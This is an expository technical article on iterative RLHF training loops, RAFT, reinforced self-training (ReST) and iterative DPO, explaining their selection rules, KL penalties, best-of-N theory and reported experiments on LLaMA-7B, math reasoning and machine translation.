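# Repeated data generation and retraining in RLHF: RAFT, reinforced self-training and DPO

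## What happens in one round of generating, scoring and retraining?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Some developers use a reinforcement learning algorithm for this last step, which samples new responses at nearly every update. Others use a simpler procedure that works in rounds. In each round, the model generates a batch of responses, and the developers score the batch, keep or rank some of it, and train the model on the result. The next round starts with the improved model.

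Three methods differ in which responses they use for training. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on the top-scoring response to each prompt. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) used every response above a threshold, and raised the threshold as training progressed. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of better and worse responses. The original DPO makes a single pass, but it becomes a loop when developers generate new pairs each round.

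### Policy, log-likelihood and supervised fine-tuning

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives a language model, and a response is the text that the model generates after it. The model builds the response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

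$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The distribution $\pi$ is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions.

These products are tiny. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) gives the example of a nine-word sentence in which each word is one token, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 equally likely tokens. The sentence has a probability of about 2.84 × 10⁻⁴¹. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of manageable numbers, about −10.4 for each token and −93 for the sentence. This sum is the log-likelihood of the response.

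Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises it. The developer collects prompts with responses worth imitating and adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, but applies it to a smaller and better dataset. The loss has no term for bad responses, so the model is trained to copy everything in the dataset, and the result depends on the choice of data. Good examples are expensive when people have to write them. As Patel points out, a person can pick the best of several responses much more easily than write a good one, and the methods in this field all use that difference.

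### Turning comparisons into scores

For example, a model asked to explain why the sky is blue might generate four responses, A, B, C and D, that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. If the prompt were an arithmetic problem or a programming exercise, a verifier (a program that checks the answer or runs tests) could supply the scores. No program can check an explanation that way, so developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons of responses and use it to score them.

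Rafailov and colleagues set out the standard recipe. The fine-tuned model generates two responses to a prompt and a human labeller marks one as better. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, then links those choices to a hidden score $r$ for each response:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

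Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the four scores above came from such a model, a labeller would choose A over D about 67% of the time and A over B about 52% of the time. To fit the reward model, developers minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the labelled pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs a single number.

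The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all four scores would leave every predicted choice the same, so comparisons between responses to one prompt don't reliably show how a 0.7 on that prompt compares with a 0.7 on another. Dong and colleagues cite this limit of the data as a reason to treat each prompt separately.

The scores are also estimates. The reward model that Dong and colleagues trained reached 75.48% accuracy on validation comparisons, against 68% for another model they tested. Even a perfect Bradley-Terry model would disagree with the labeller almost half the time on a pair as close as A and B, so not all of the remaining quarter is model error.

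### Reward minus a penalty for drift

A policy trained only to raise its score can wander into text that the reward model rates highly and people do not. The usual RLHF objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model that training started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

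The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and the coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

Suppose, unrealistically, that A, B, C and D are the only possible responses and that the reference model gives each a probability of one quarter. The reference model's average score is 0.625 and its KL divergence from itself is zero, so its objective is 0.625 for any beta. A policy that always gives A scores 0.9, but its KL divergence from the reference model is log 4, about 1.39. Its objective is therefore 0.76 when beta is 0.1, which is better than the reference model's, but only 0.21 when beta is 0.5, which is worse.

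According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety where the policy might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, add that optimising the reward with no penalty makes a model's text less coherent. Dong and colleagues choose this direction of the divergence because it averages over the new policy's responses, so the log ratio becomes very large wherever the policy favours text that the reference model would almost never produce.

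### Why developers looked for something simpler than PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the standard algorithm for this objective in early RLHF work. PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them, subtracts the KL penalty, and compares the result with the one predicted by an extra network called a critic. It then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than predicted and lowers the probability of the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio, which helps keep one batch of samples from moving the policy very far.

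PPO takes a lot of memory. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) counts four models in the simplest common setup: the policy and the critic, which are both trained, and the reference model and the reward model, which are frozen. Ahmadian and colleagues add that PPO is sensitive to its settings and takes specialist knowledge to tune. It also takes time. Gulcehre and colleagues observe that the policy has to keep generating samples and the reward model has to keep scoring them throughout training, which takes more compute as either network gets larger.

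Each of the 2023 methods reduces these computing demands. RAFT separates generation, scoring and training, so only one model has to be in memory at a time. ReST uses each batch for several rounds of training, and DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. Ahmadian and colleagues instead kept reinforcement learning but simplified PPO. In their runs, the clipping rule took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and turning it off did not meaningfully change the results. So at least some of the computing demands came from PPO in particular.

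A later algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses the group's average score in place of the critic's forecast. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that would give the four responses about the sky +0.275, +0.175, −0.025 and −0.425. All four contribute to the update, in proportion to their distance from the average.

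### Generate, score, select, train

The simpler loops share four steps.

1. Generate: sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score: rate each response with a person, a reward model, a verifier or a language model acting as judge.
3. Select: keep some responses, or arrange them in pairs.
4. Train: update the policy on what is left.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle in current practice and calls its steps data acquisition, data selection and model optimisation. It uses the term self-improvement only for loops that run without continuing human annotation, though these loops may use reward models and verifiers.

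Generation needs some randomness, because identical responses would get the same score and none could be selected over the others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that successful runs have sampled 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, commonly at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. Raising the temperature spreads probability across more tokens.

A developer can also stop after the third step and return the highest-scoring of the N sampled responses to the user. This is called best-of-N sampling. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but the model has to generate N responses to every question. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds the fourth step, which trains the policy on its own better responses so that a single sample comes closer to what best-of-N would have picked.

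The methods differ most in how they select. For the four responses about the sky, with ReST's thresholds set at 0.7 and then 0.85, the choices are these:

| Response | Score | RAFT | ReST, threshold 0.7 | ReST, threshold 0.85 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | train | train | train | chosen |
| B | 0.8 | discard | train | discard | unused |
| C | 0.6 | discard | discard | discard | unused |
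| D | 0.2 | discard | discard | discard | rejected |

RAFT and ReST then apply the SFT loss to the responses they keep (ReST also allows other losses). This makes D less likely only indirectly, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. DPO trains on D explicitly as the worse response. Pairing the best response with the worst is one of several conventions, and Lanchantin and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and stability.

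Subtracting 0.1 from every score changes none of the Bradley-Terry probabilities. RAFT still picks A and DPO still pairs A with D, since both choices depend only on the ranking. But ReST with a threshold of 0.7 now keeps only A, because B's score is exactly 0.7 and the rule requires a score above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, ReST keeps nothing. Selecting by threshold therefore requires thresholds that fit the scorer's scale.

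Selecting across prompts raises a similar difficulty. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives one training example per prompt, while keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall gives two for one prompt and none for another, whose best response scored only 0.6. Dropping that prompt may be sensible if the model handles it badly, but the scorer may just give low scores to that kind of question.

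A verifier scores each response only as right or wrong, so responses are sorted into two groups instead of ranked. For mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues formed pairs by drawing one correct and one incorrect response at random. They skipped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, which removed roughly half of the mathematics samples from each batch in their runs.

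### How fresh the responses are

A batch of responses becomes outdated as soon as training begins, because it came from the policy before the update. Once the policy has learned to avoid responses like D, it needs new examples of whatever it now does badly. Responses from the current policy, or a very recent copy of it, are called on-policy data.

Lanchantin and colleagues describe how often the generating model is refreshed with a single number, $s$, which counts the parameter updates between one refresh and the next. Online training has $s = 1$, so the newest version of the policy generates the responses for every update. In offline training $s$ is infinite, because all the responses are generated before training starts. Values in between are semi-online, and their experiments used 5, 10 and 100. A larger $s$ lets many machines generate responses in parallel without waiting for the latest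 parameters.

PPO is fully or almost fully online, while DPO as Rafailov and colleagues first described it is offline. RAFT and ReST are semi-online because they update the generator once per round. Iterative DPO is also semi-online because it trains on a whole set of pairs before the new policy generates the next set.

### Self-training and expert iteration

This loop is older than the language models it now trains. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that learns from a small labelled dataset, labels a larger unlabelled one, and retrains on the labels that clear a confidence threshold. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) mentions a 1995 use of self-training to identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word in a sentence. ReST, short for reinforced self-training, takes part of its name from this method. It replaces the classifier's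 confidence in its own labels with the score of a separate reward model, so it can reject a response to which the policy assigns a high probability.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced a closer precursor, expert iteration, and tested it on Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. The expert was a tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations before choosing a move, and the apprentice was a neural network that picks a move immediately. In each iteration, the apprentice played games against itself, and the search found better moves in the positions that arose. The apprentice was then trained to imitate those moves, and the improved apprentice guided the next search.

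A search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of games against the same search without one, whereas the unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The final program, which started with no knowledge of strategy, beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

In a language-model loop, the policy is the apprentice, and sampling many responses and keeping the best replaces the slow expert. The analogy is weaker for scoring, because a reward model only estimates what people would prefer, whereas the rules of Hex determine the winner. Expert iteration therefore carries over most directly to tasks with a verifier.

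Researchers still use the name "expert iteration". *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write checkable specifications for programs, reports three rounds of it on Qwen3.8-27B. The model made 12,225 attempts, each with several chances to repair its own output. Of these, 4,960 passed the checks and yielded 6,652 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The first two rounds sampled from the same model, and only the third sampled from a model trained on the earlier rounds' output.

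## How does RAFT learn from the best of many samples?

If only the score matters, the best possible policy always answers a prompt with the highest-scoring response. Nobody can search all possible responses to find it, so in RAFT, short for Reward rAnked FineTuning, Dong and colleagues sample a few from the current policy and fine-tune it on the best. They argue that a fixed set of good responses would have to cover almost everything the best policy might write, whereas a policy that generates its own data can keep adding to the set as it improves.

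One round, with the settings of their main experiment, runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 2,048 prompts.
2. Sample N responses to each prompt from the current policy, where N is 8, 16 or 32.
3. Score every response with the reward model and keep the top one for each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the current policy on the 2,048 kept responses, going through them twice, with the ordinary SFT loss.

Each round uses a new batch of prompts, and Dong and colleagues stop training when the average reward has stayed near the same level for three rounds in a row. Besides the usual fine-tuning settings, a developer only has to choose the batch size, the value of N, the sampling temperature and, optionally, the strength of a KL penalty.

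### Ranking within a prompt

RAFT selects among the responses to a prompt only by rank, so shifting or rescaling their scores doesn't change which it picks. PPO is more sensitive to these changes because the size of a score affects the size of the update. Dong and colleagues subtracted 4.82 from all their rewards so that PPO's rewards would start near zero.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-N sampling produces essentially the same distribution of responses as optimising the penalised RLHF objective after a particular order-preserving change to the reward.

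The drawback of ranking is that RAFT ignores how large the differences in reward are. A response that won by 0.01 gets the same weight in training as one that won by 0.7. But picking the wrong response does little harm when two are that close, so Dong and colleagues expected RAFT to tolerate errors in the scores. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the rewards, RAFT with N = 32 trained almost as before, while PPO converged more slowly and reached a lower true reward.

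Ahmadian and colleagues later found a limit to this robustness. They compared RAFT with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), a reinforcement learning method that trains on every response to a prompt and measures each one against the average of the others. With noise of 3 or 5, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's. If noise gives a bad response the highest reward, RAFT has no other response to learn from on that prompt. Ranking is therefore more robust than PPO at moderate noise, but not more robust in general.

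### Adding a KL penalty before ranking

RAFT has no KL term in its training loss. Dong and colleagues instead subtract the penalty from each response's score and rank the results:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the example about the sky, with beta at 0.1, suppose that after a few rounds the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to produce A and equally likely to produce B. A's score drops from 0.9 to about 0.76 and B's stays at 0.8, so RAFT trains on B. In the first round, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log ratio is zero and the penalty has no effect.

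The penalty also brings back some dependence on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would make the same beta ten times weaker relative to them, so a developer who changes the reward model may have to retune beta.

In the original experiments, with N = 8 and a temperature of 1.0, raising the penalty weight beta from 0 to 0.1 kept the policy closer to its starting point and lowered the final reward from 2.143 to 2.029. Perplexity (explained below) and diversity barely changed. Computing the penalty takes an extra pass through both models, and Dong and colleagues let developers decide whether the constraint is worth the extra computation.

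RAFT did badly with stronger penalties. Ahmadian and colleagues tried betas of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 with two samples per prompt, and RAFT ended with a lower reward than RLOO and a larger distance from the reference model. They attribute this to the penalty changing which response ranks highest. Another reason is probably that the penalty affects only the selection. Once RAFT has selected a response, the SFT loss raises its probability however far the policy has already drifted from the reference model.

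### How much one round can gain

Suppose that fine-tuning works perfectly, so that one sample from the new policy is as good as the best of N samples from the old one. To see how often the new policy wins, draw N + 1 responses from the old policy and set one aside at random. Each is equally likely to be the highest-scoring, so the one set aside is the best with probability 1/(N + 1). The best of the other N therefore wins with probability

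$$P(\text{best of } N \text{ beats a fresh sample}) = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

This is 80% for N = 4, 89% for N = 8 and 97% for N = 32.

The argument assumes that no two responses tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, count a tie as half a win and prove that N/(N + 1) is then only an upper bound on the win rate. The true rate can be much lower when a verifier marks responses only as right or wrong. If a policy solves a problem half the time, the best of many samples is almost certainly correct, but it ties with the half of the policy's responses that are also correct. Its win rate therefore can't exceed 75%, however large N becomes.

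Beirami and colleagues also derive the exact distribution of the selected response when all scores differ. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

The first term is the chance that all N samples score no higher than $y$, and the second removes the cases in which all of them score lower. If A, B, C and D each start with a probability of one quarter and N = 4, their probabilities become 68.4%, 25.4%, 5.9% and 0.4%. The average score rises from 0.625 to 0.854. The new policy beats the old one 78% of the time, slightly less than the formula's 80%, because both may produce the same response.

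Its KL divergence from the old policy is 0.59. Many earlier papers calculated this divergence as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 0.64 here. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, too, is an upper bound. The bound is about 2.5 for N = 32, so even a large N can move the policy only a limited distance in one round.

The average reward has a ceiling as well. If all scores lie in a range of width $B$, Dong and colleagues show that

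$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le N} r(x,y_i)\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + B\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{2}}$$

Going from 8 samples to 32 takes four times as much generation but raises the maximum possible gain by only 29%. The bound is also loose: with scores between 0 and 1 and N = 4, it allows a gain of 0.83, while the gain in the example was 0.23. Dong and colleagues conclude from the slow growth that repeating the loop with a moderate N is better than drawing a huge number of samples once.

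### The LLaMA-7B experiment

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, using HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses from 112,000 training examples. Then they trained the fine-tuned model separately with RAFT and PPO, on the 82,147 prompts no longer than 256 tokens. They used the same reward model for both methods and tested the results on 4,608 other prompts.

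| | Average reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −0.435 | 4.781 | 119.9 |
| After SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
| RAFT, N = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |
| Preferred responses in the dataset | 1.873 | – | 154.2 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, here held-out responses that people had preferred, so lower is better. RAFT and PPO both raised the reward above that of the preferred human-labelled responses, and both made perplexity somewhat worse than it was after SFT. RAFT ended with a higher reward and lower perplexity than PPO. The PPO figures come from a run with a KL coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 0.05, PPO reached a reward of about 2.16, closer to RAFT's, but its perplexity rose to 4.469.

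A high reward could partly reflect flaws in the reward model, since RAFT and PPO both trained against it. Dong and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 and seven human experts compare responses to 100 random test prompts. The experts didn't know which model had produced which response, and GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order. Against PPO with the 0.1 coefficient, the experts preferred RAFT 66 times, PPO 14 times and neither 20 times. GPT-4 gave RAFT 65 wins and 32 losses.

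The human result was closer against the higher-scoring PPO model, at 44 wins, 32 losses and 24 ties. A fair coin tossed 76 times would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The difference was clearer in GPT-4's judgments, with 69 wins and 28 losses.

The two methods also trained different numbers of parameters. RAFT updated all the weights, but PPO ran out of memory on the eight 48-gigabyte GPUs, so Dong and colleagues ran it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Limited memory also kept the reward model at three billion parameters. A 13-billion version was more accurate (81.73% on validation comparisons, against 75.79% for the best smaller one) and would have fitted into RAFT's separate scoring step. The experiment is good evidence of what each method could do on that hardware, but weaker evidence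 that RAFT's update is better than PPO's.

Ahmadian and colleagues repeated the comparison on HH-RLHF with a Llama-7B model and found an even larger difference. With four samples per prompt, RAFT's responses beat the dataset's preferred ones 63.3% of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 32.0% for PPO's. But PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 62.4 for RAFT's, which suggests that PPO had converged on very short answers in that run.

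### Choosing N and the temperature

Increasing the number of samples, N, raised the final reward, though each additional sample added less. At a temperature of 0.85, the reward was 2.180 for N = 8, 2.251 for N = 16 and 2.329 for N = 32, with identical perplexity in all three cases. In a direct comparison at a temperature of 1.0, human experts preferred the N = 32 model 40 times and the N = 8 model 24 times, with 36 ties.

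Temperature had less effect on reward and more on variety. With N = 8, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the final reward from 2.198 to 2.143. The number of word pairs that appeared only once in the test responses rose from about 109,000 to 118,000, more than the model had produced after SFT. Dong and colleagues suggest using the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensibly and making up the lost reward with a larger N. They warn that their starting model might insert random symbols into its responses at temperatures above 1.0.

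In these runs, fine-tuning fell short of the perfect copying assumed above. At a temperature of 1.0, the best of 32 responses from the starting model scored 3.43 on average, while a single response after all the RAFT training scored 2.294. RAFT captured a good part of the benefit of best-of-32 sampling without generating 32 responses to each user's question, but a developer willing to generate them could have had a higher reward from the starting model.

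### What the discarded responses cost

With N = 32, each round generates 2,048 × 32 = 65,536 responses to obtain 2,048 training examples. The other 63,488 are used only for comparison. Runs with N = 32 typically took 10 to 12 rounds, or roughly 655,000 to 786,000 responses in total. Runs with N = 8 generated 16,384 responses per round and needed 15 to 18 rounds, so their total was less than half as large.

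Computing time rose more slowly than the number of responses. Averaged over three runs at a temperature of 1.0, training took 5 hours for N = 8, 6.05 for N = 16 and 7.05 for N = 32. Fewer rounds meant less fine-tuning and less time loading models. The fastest PPO configuration took about 8.7 hours, even though it trained only the LoRA matrices. RAFT can use any technique that speeds up generation, because generation is a separate step that doesn't have to keep the intermediate values needed for a gradient.

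The responses that RAFT discards still contain information. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO with two samples per prompt roughly matched or beat RAFT with four. Averaged over three combinations of model and dataset, RLOO's win rate was 61.3% and RAFT's was 59.5%. RLOO needed fewer samples because it learns from the worse responses as well as the best one.

A batch that took a lot of compute to produce can also be used to train several models. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller and weaker model, on the responses that RAFT had selected from LLaMA-7B. Its reward rose from −1.23 to 0.739, compared with only 0.210 when RAFT used GPT-Neo's own samples. A developer with a family of models could therefore generate responses once with the largest, score them, and train all the models on the selected set.

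The same loop works for image generators. Dong and colleagues used it to improve small images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, ranking samples with a model that predicts how attractive people find a picture. The average score on the training prompts rose from 4.63 to 6.14 in 8.4 minutes on one GPU. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method designed for this type of image model, took 415 minutes to achieve similar results.

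### GVM-RAFT: more samples for harder prompts

RAFT draws the same number of responses for every prompt. When a verifier scores responses to mathematics problems, developers usually keep all the correct ones, so easy problems supply more training examples than hard ones. With eight responses per problem, a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time contributes an average of 7.2 examples, while one that it solves 10% of the time contributes 0.8.

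*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao et al., 2025) proposes GVM-RAFT, a version of RAFT that divides the sampling budget unevenly. The paper treats the written reasoning as a hidden variable, because the training data contains only problems and final answers. Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for such cases, alternates between estimating the hidden variable and fitting the model to that estimate. Sampling reasoning that leads to the right answer corresponds to the first step, and fine-tuning on that reasoning corresponds to the second.

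Seen this way, the kept responses are a sample from which the algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. The estimate is noisy for any problem with few correct responses. If problem $i$ has success rate $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ samples, it yields about $p_i n_i$ correct responses, and the total variance of the gradient is at most

$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i\, n_i}$$

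where $G_i$ measures the size of the gradient from a correct response to that problem. For a fixed total number of samples, this sum is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $G_i / \sqrt{p_i}$.

If the two problems above have equal $G_i$, the rule gives the hard problem three times as many samples as the easy one. With 16 samples in total, the hard problem gets 12 and the easy one gets 4, and the expected numbers of correct responses become 1.2 and 3.6. The variance bound falls by 20%. The easy problem still supplies more examples, but the imbalance drops from 9:1 to 3:1.

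Followed literally, the rule would spend enormous numbers of samples on problems that the model can't solve or whose reference answer is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore add a correction for very low success rates. With their settings, the number of samples is proportional to

$$\frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + 0.001/p_i}}$$

For equal $G_i$, a problem gets the most samples when the policy's success rate on it is about 3%, and fewer when the rate is higher or lower. A problem that the policy solves once in a thousand attempts gets no more samples than one it always solves.

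Since $p_i$ and $G_i$ aren't known in advance, the algorithm first estimates both from a pilot set of responses to each problem. It then distributes the main budget and trains for about ten updates before estimating $p_i$ and $G_i$ again. Yao and colleagues added this method to RAFT++, a variant of RAFT with PPO-style clipping, and tested it on two Qwen2.5-Math models, averaging accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

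| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.94% | 23.39% |
| RAFT++ | 36.42% | 49.06% |
| GVM-RAFT++ | 39.64% | 49.13% |

The smaller model gained 3.2 percentage points and the larger one almost nothing. The same sampling rule improved GRPO by 2.3 points on the smaller model and 0.8 on the larger.

Yao and colleagues also report that GVM-RAFT++ learned two to four times as fast on the smaller model, measured in parameter updates, which leaves out the pilot samples. In the configuration with a twofold speed-up, the pilot stage drew eight responses per problem and the main stage drew an average of eight more, so each problem needed about twice as much generation as with RAFT++. Much of the saving in updates may therefore disappear when generation takes most of the time. The fourfold speed-up, with 32 responses per problem in each stage, leaves more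 room for a real saving.

The pilot stage can also rule out problems the model is able to solve. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, it has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts. The problem's estimated success rate is then zero, so it gets none of the main budget. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares several authors with the RAFT and GVM-RAFT papers, points out that this discards many of the problems that most need extra samples.

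One of their remedies is to reuse an estimate of each problem's success rate from earlier passes through the data, with a starting assumption that keeps the estimate above zero. Another is to keep sampling each problem until it has produced enough correct and incorrect responses, up to a limit. A problem with success rate $p_i$ takes $1/p_i$ attempts on average to produce one correct response, so hard problems receive more samples without a separate estimate.

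Xiong and colleagues tested the second remedy with a GRPO-style update instead of RAFT, sampling up to 32 responses per problem and training on four of them. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.6% accuracy on their benchmarks, compared with 45.3% for GRPO with four samples and 47.3% with sixteen. Each update took 2.8 times as long as with four-sample GRPO. On the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.6%, and each update took 1.6 times as long.

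*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) again aims to minimise gradient variance, but uses a statistical model to predict each problem's success rate before any sampling. It also sets a minimum and maximum number of responses for every problem, because too few are unlikely to include both right and wrong answers, and too many from one problem may lead to overfitting.

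## How does reinforced self-training reuse each batch of samples?

RAFT generates new responses before each round of fine-tuning and trains on one response per prompt. ReST trains on the same batch several times, selecting responses more strictly each time. Gulcehre and colleagues organise this as two nested loops. The outer loop, Grow, generates and scores a large dataset, and the inner loop, Improve, fine-tunes the policy on increasingly high-scoring subsets of it. One round of ReST is a Grow step followed by all of its Improve steps.

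### The Grow and Improve loops

ReST starts from a policy that developers have already fine-tuned on a dataset of prompts and human-written responses. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Grow: sample many responses to each prompt from the current policy, add the original human-written pairs, and score everything with the reward model.
2. Improve: set a threshold $\tau$ above the average score of the batch and fine-tune the policy on the examples that score higher. Stop when the reward on held-out prompts no longer rises.
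3. Raise the threshold and fine-tune the resulting policy again, at a lower learning rate. Repeat this until the last threshold.
4. Go back to step 1 with the final policy.

The filter is a function that equals 1 for examples above the threshold and 0 for the rest:

$$F(x,y;\tau) = \mathbf{1}\big[R(x,y) > \tau\big]$$

Each Improve step minimises the training loss over the examples that pass:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_g}\big[F(x,y;\tau)\,\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

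Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the dataset from the Grow step, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ is usually the SFT loss.

In the example about the sky, a threshold of 0.7 keeps A and B. A policy that produced only these two responses, equally often, would score 0.85 on average, up from 0.625. Raising the threshold to 0.85 keeps only A, which would raise the average to 0.9, and the policy generates no new responses between the two steps.

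If fine-tuning could copy the kept examples perfectly, training directly on A would give the same result and the first step would be unnecessary. Raising the threshold gradually helps because a high threshold leaves few examples, and language models quickly overfit small datasets. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore start each Improve step from a policy that has already learned from the larger, less selective set, and lower the learning rate as the data shrinks.

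The human-written pairs stay in the mixture to stop the policy from drifting too far, but the filter removes poor human translations just as it removes poor generated ones.

### What each Improve step saves

Sampling is slow because the policy generates every response one token at a time. In one of the translation experiments, one Grow step produced 16 million translations, 100 for each source sentence. Four Improve steps used that batch, whereas generating a new batch before each one would have taken 64 million translations. The reward model also had to score each translation only once.

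The disadvantage of reusing a batch is that it becomes outdated. At the start of the first Improve step, the filtered loss gives nearly the same update as an online reinforcement learning method with rewards of 0 and 1. By the fourth step, the filter still selects from translations that the older policy generated, so further progress eventually requires another Grow step.

Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as a special case of ReST, with one Improve step per Grow step and a threshold at a fixed quantile of the current scores. The two methods match exactly only if the quantile is applied to each prompt separately. With 32 responses per prompt, RAFT keeps the highest-scoring one, or about 3%.

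"Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" also tests a separate threshold for each sentence, since a single threshold for all sentences can leave the hardest ones with no training data. One version sets the threshold at a percentile of the rewards for a sentence's 100 candidate translations. The reward increased as the percentile rose, but levelled off after the 90th, which keeps the ten best candidates. Another version sets the threshold between the sentence's mean and maximum reward. Both gave results similar to a shared threshold, so on this task the repeated Improve steps seem to matter more than how the threshold is defined.

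### The translation experiments

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation, for which good automatic scorers already existed. They used IWSLT 2014 (German to English), WMT 2020 (Chinese to English) and an internal dataset of web text (English to Chinese). The reward model, Metric X, scores a translation against the source sentence, without a human reference translation. They rescaled its scores to between 0 and 1 and took their thresholds from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99.

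The average reward rose with every Improve step on all three datasets. "Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" also compared ReST with PPO on IWSLT 2014, and reported the rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training on IWSLT 2014 | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
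| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6 |

Training on the unfiltered batch added only 1 point, so nearly all of the first round's gain came from selection. The second Grow step added 5.3 points but doubled the number of generated translations to 32 million. On the web dataset, a second Grow step added only 0.8 points.

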